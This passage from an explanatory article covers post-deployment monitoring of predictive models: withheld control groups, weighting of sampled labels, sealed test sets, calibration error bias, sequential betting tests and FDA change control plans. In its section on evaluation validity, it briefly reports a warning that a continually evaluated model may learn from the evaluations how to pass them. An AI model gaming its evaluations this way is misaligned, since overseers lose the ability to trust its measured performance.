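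Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how large a withheld group should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin. A larger group provides better data for the next version of the score, but more women go without the current one. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,000, or 2.6%. By the paper's figures, withholding the score from that many women would cause at most a few dozen extra cases. Since about 2.4% of pregnancies lead to pre-eclampsia, a group this size would also be large enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

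Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding forecasts from some people can be more ethical than giving them to everyone, because otherwise everyone gets forecasts from an outdated or biased model. Under their assumptions, the total loss grows at least in proportion to the population, $N$, if the model is never updated or is retrained on outcomes its forecasts have influenced. Withholding some forecasts can slow that growth to $N^{2/3}$. They accept that the argument fails where every patient must get a score. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) adds that regulations and practical constraints can also rule out withholding forecasts.

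Doctors may also learn how the model behaves and use that knowledge when treating patients whose forecasts are withheld. Assigning separate doctors to the withheld group would reduce this problem. Untreated patients with visible forecasts can't replace the withheld group, because doctors tend to leave low-risk patients untreated.

A smaller experiment can show whether forecasts affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare what happens afterwards. If the event has probability $\alpha_0$ after a "no" and $\alpha_1$ after a "yes", and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two, they estimate that each group needs

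$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}$$

cases for a test at the 5% level. Detecting a difference between 30% and 24% takes about 420 cases per group, while a difference between 30% and 29% takes about 16,000. At these sizes the test would find a real effect only about half the time, so a careful experimenter would use at least twice as many. The method also assumes that forecasts affect everyone in the same way, and it gives people predictions that carry no information. The researchers propose it for the period before deployment, when developers are still collecting data.

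### Labelling some of the cases the system skips

When a model's decisions determine which cases get labels, as in lending, a developer can also label a random share of the cases that would otherwise go unlabeled. Suppose 1,000 cases have a forecast of 30%. The system always labels 800 of them and labels each of the other 200 with probability 0.1.

| | Cases | Labelled | Events among labelled | Weight | Estimated events |
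|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always labelled | 800 | 800 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Usually skipped | 200 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 140 |

The naive rate is 174 events in 820 labelled cases, or 21%, which makes the forecast look much too high. The correction weights each label by one over the probability $\pi_i$ of obtaining it:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ labelled}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{160 + 14/0.1}{1000} = 0.30.$$

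This works because a case with a one-in-ten chance of being labeled counts ten times when it is labeled, so on average it counts once.

The drawback is a noisier estimate. One more event among the 20 labelled cases would raise the estimate by a full percentage point. Each event in the full set adds $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$ to the variance of the estimated total, so if the skipped cases contain 140 events, they add $140 \times 9 = 1260$. The standard deviation is then about 35 events, or 3.5 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from chance differences in how many cases get a label. Multiplying the event rate among the labelled skipped cases (70%) by the known number of skipped cases (200) gives the same 140 events and reduces the standard deviation to about 2 points. If the system labelled only 1% of skipped cases, each labelled event would count as 100 events, and there would be a 13%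 chance that no skipped case got a label.

The weighted figure still doesn't show that the 30% forecast is right on average but wrong for both groups, whose rates are 20% and 70%. A developer should therefore report the groups separately when there are enough labels.

The method requires the system to record each probability and keep it above zero. For example, no weight can make up for applicants whom a lender always rejects. When people rather than software decide, someone has to estimate the probabilities, which can change as people come to trust the model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that probabilities near zero, even when known exactly, can make a monitoring system raise too many false alarms.

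People who supply labels should not see the model's output. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readings in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. They also recommend randomly reviewing cases where the model and an automated judge agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

### Monitoring only ordinary care

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also ask whether a hospital can avoid weights by monitoring only patients who received ordinary care. Most of these patients have low forecasts, so the model's overall accuracy and AUROC on them are misleading. Its calibration on them can still be sound if doctors' decisions depend only on the forecast. In that case, among patients with a forecast of 30%, those who received ordinary care have the same underlying risk as the rest.

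A hospital can detect changes in a model's calibration even when doctors use information missing from the record, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors treat the sicker patients among those with a forecast of 30%, so that the untreated patients' risk is always 5 points below the whole group's. If the untreated patients' risk rises from 25% to 30%, the whole group's risk has also risen by 5 points. But if doctors started treating more of the sicker patients, the bias could change, and the hospital could mistake that change for a fault in the model.

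The outcomes used to monitor an evolving model must be separate from those used to update it. Otherwise the same chance events affect both the model and its test. One solution is to assign each new case at random to either monitoring or updating.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated 12 kinds of sudden change in a model that predicts returns to hospital. Monitoring the recorded outcomes without any correction detected the change fastest in some cases but was among the slowest methods in others. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, the most powerful tested whether forecasts were too extreme for any group of patients. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, who were less common in ordinary practice, but slowed it when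 the change affected patients without them.

### A frozen model and a sealed test set

If an updated model's calibration gets worse, the cause could be either the update or a change in the world. Running a frozen copy of the old model on the same cases, without showing anyone its forecasts, helps to tell which. If both versions get worse by the same amount, the cases have probably changed, but if only the new version gets worse, the update is the more likely cause. Running the frozen copy takes extra computing, and the comparison isn't fully fair, because people acted on the new model's forecasts and might have acted differently on the old one's.

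A new trial of every model version would show whether each update helps, but this is rarely practical, so researchers have tried to reuse old trials. *Just Trial Once* (2025) does so by assuming that, for a given action, a better-performing model never leads to worse patient outcomes. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) also considers whether the model is right about each individual. These methods produce a range of possible effects, which may be too wide to tell whether an update helps.

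A test set that never enters training requires fewer resources, but it becomes less reliable with reuse. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that it stops being independent once its results guide revisions, even if the developer never trains on it. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a developer tests each on 600 questions and keeps the best. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the winner will on average appear about 3.7 points better than it is. A company that updates every five hours produces more than 30 versions a week. Before releasing one, it needs to test it on cases that played no part in choosing it, or follow a rule fixed in advance that limits how much the team learns from each test.

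### How chance and averaging distort the figures

The ECE is biased upwards in small samples. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin differs from the average confidence by chance, and taking absolute values turns every difference into a positive error. For a bin with $n_b$ answers and confidence $p$, the expected gap is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}}.$$

With 600 answers spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of about 0.04 on average. The average is about 0.13 with the same 600 answers in 100 bins, and about 0.013 with 6,000 answers in ten bins. If an update makes a model skip more cases, fewer labels arrive, and the ECE can rise even though calibration has not changed. A developer can allow for this by simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities and reporting the simulated ECE beside the measured one.

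A single figure also combines different faults, so Sumit and colleagues measured drift from a calibrated start and reported it separately from discrimination. They also found that rounding stored probabilities can distort AUROC. Their original model had a confidence of at least 0.999999 in 283 of its 600 answers. Rounding would have tied many answers, and any method that made the model less confident would then have seemed to improve its ranking. Sumit and colleagues avoided this by keeping exact log-probabilities.

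Averaging over tasks can hide failures too. In one run by Shihab and colleagues, coverage averaged about 88% over six tasks after the fourth round of training, close to the 90% target, but coverage on individual tasks ranged from 75% to 99%.

Late outcomes cause a different error. Suppose a hospital forecasts which patients will return within 30 days. If it checks the forecasts after ten days and counts everyone who hasn't returned as a success, the return rate will look too low. The hospital should include only patients whose 30 days have passed. But a company that updates its model every five hours would release another 144 versions during a 30-day wait, so the result would describe a model it no longer uses.

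One response is to use a substitute for the outcome that is available sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The comparison gives earlier warnings, but the extracted diagnoses can be wrong.

### Betting against the forecasts

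An ordinary statistical test assumes that the amount of data was fixed in advance. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that a developer who checks calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. Testing only at the end of the year can miss miscalibration. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather model whose forecasts are biased one way for six months and the other way for the next six. The errors cancel, so the full-year test detects neither bias.

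Arnold and colleagues solve both problems with a test that works like a series of bets. In a simple version, a model assigns probability $p$ to an event.

1. The tester starts with an imaginary £1.
2. Before each outcome, the tester chooses a rival probability $q$, using only past data.
3. If the event happens, the money is multiplied by $q/p$. If it doesn't, the money is multiplied by $(1-q)/(1-p)$.
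4. The tester raises an alarm if the total ever reaches £20.

With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.4$, the money grows by a third when the event happens and shrinks by a seventh when it doesn't. If the forecasts are right, the expected multiplier is

$$0.3 \times \tfrac43 + 0.7 \times \tfrac67 = 1,$$

so the tester cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks. If the event really happens 40% of the time, the money typically grows by about 2.3% per case and reaches £20 after roughly 130 cases. To catch errors in the other direction as well, the tester can put 50p on $q = 0.4$ and 50p on $q = 0.2$, which delays this alarm to about 160 cases.

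The forecast can differ from case to case, and the developer can update the model between bets, because each bet concerns only the forecast in use at the time. But the test checks forecasts only against the outcomes it is given, so if those come from treated patients, it may reject a forecast that is right about the risk without treatment.

Farran adapts the idea to detect changes in calibration, so a model that was always equally overconfident does not set off the alarm. Since a change could come at any time, the method starts a new series of bets at every observation and gives later series less money. The series that starts at observation $\tau$ must multiply its stake by $20\,\tau(\tau+1)$ to raise an alarm by itself. For a change after 2,500 observations, that factor is about 125 million, which takes roughly six times as much evidence as a factor of 20. Evidence of the change also weakens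 as the new pattern makes up more of the record. Restarting the test with every update would keep the history short but give each version its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

When outcomes arrive late, the tester has to place new bets before earlier ones are settled, so the test needs another adjustment. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, examine monthly forecasts up to a year ahead. For 12-month forecasts, the tester can keep 12 separate accounts, one for forecasts made each January, one for each February, and so on, so that every bet in an account is settled before the next is placed. For the tester to be able to raise an alarm at any time, the average of the accounts' highest totals has to reach about £135 instead of £20. Grob and colleagues found that one standard family of models was overconfident, with clear failures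 in the United States during the financial crisis and in the euro area when inflation rose after the pandemic.

Other recent tests check for specific faults. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes each month's total number of defaults as given and tests whether the model's predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger it. *Bet on Features* (2026) lets the bets depend on features of each case, which could expose a forecast that is right only on average, like the 30% above. It tests quantile forecasts, but the same idea works for probabilities.

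### How long an evaluation stays valid

These measurements describe a model that may soon change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life. It suggests that regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation if it drifts further. Developers could also log what each update taught the model, and reports could state how long their findings should remain valid. The Initiative says none of these proposals is fully developed, and warns that a continuously evaluated model may learn from the evaluations how to pass them.

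A drift limit can be made precise for coverage. By the earlier bound from Shihab and colleagues, coverage that starts at 90% stays above 87% as long as the largest gap between the old and new score distributions is below 3 points. But checking such a small gap takes many labels. With 200 labelled cases, a standard bound guarantees only that the measured score distribution is within about 10 points of the true one, at 95% confidence. Getting within 3 points takes about 2,000 cases. The limit would also have to cover changes in the questions users ask.

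Some medical systems already define a trigger for retesting a model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that tracks calibration and differences in performance between patient groups. If a measure crosses its limit, the model goes back to running silently while the hospital tests it again. If the problem remains, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

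In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get changes to medical software authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Its 2025 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, covers devices that use AI. The plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. The guidance also explains which changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

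According to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 found that most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use such a plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

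A plan agreed in advance can also let a harmful update through if it specifies the wrong test. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that letting developers update risk models without new approval could leave biases caused by the updating undetected. In the earlier radiotherapy example, the retrained model would pass a calibration check on outcomes observed under deployment. The update would fail if the plan instead required a check on a withheld group under the hospital's old policy of treating everyone, because 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours in that group would survive, not the forecast 20%.
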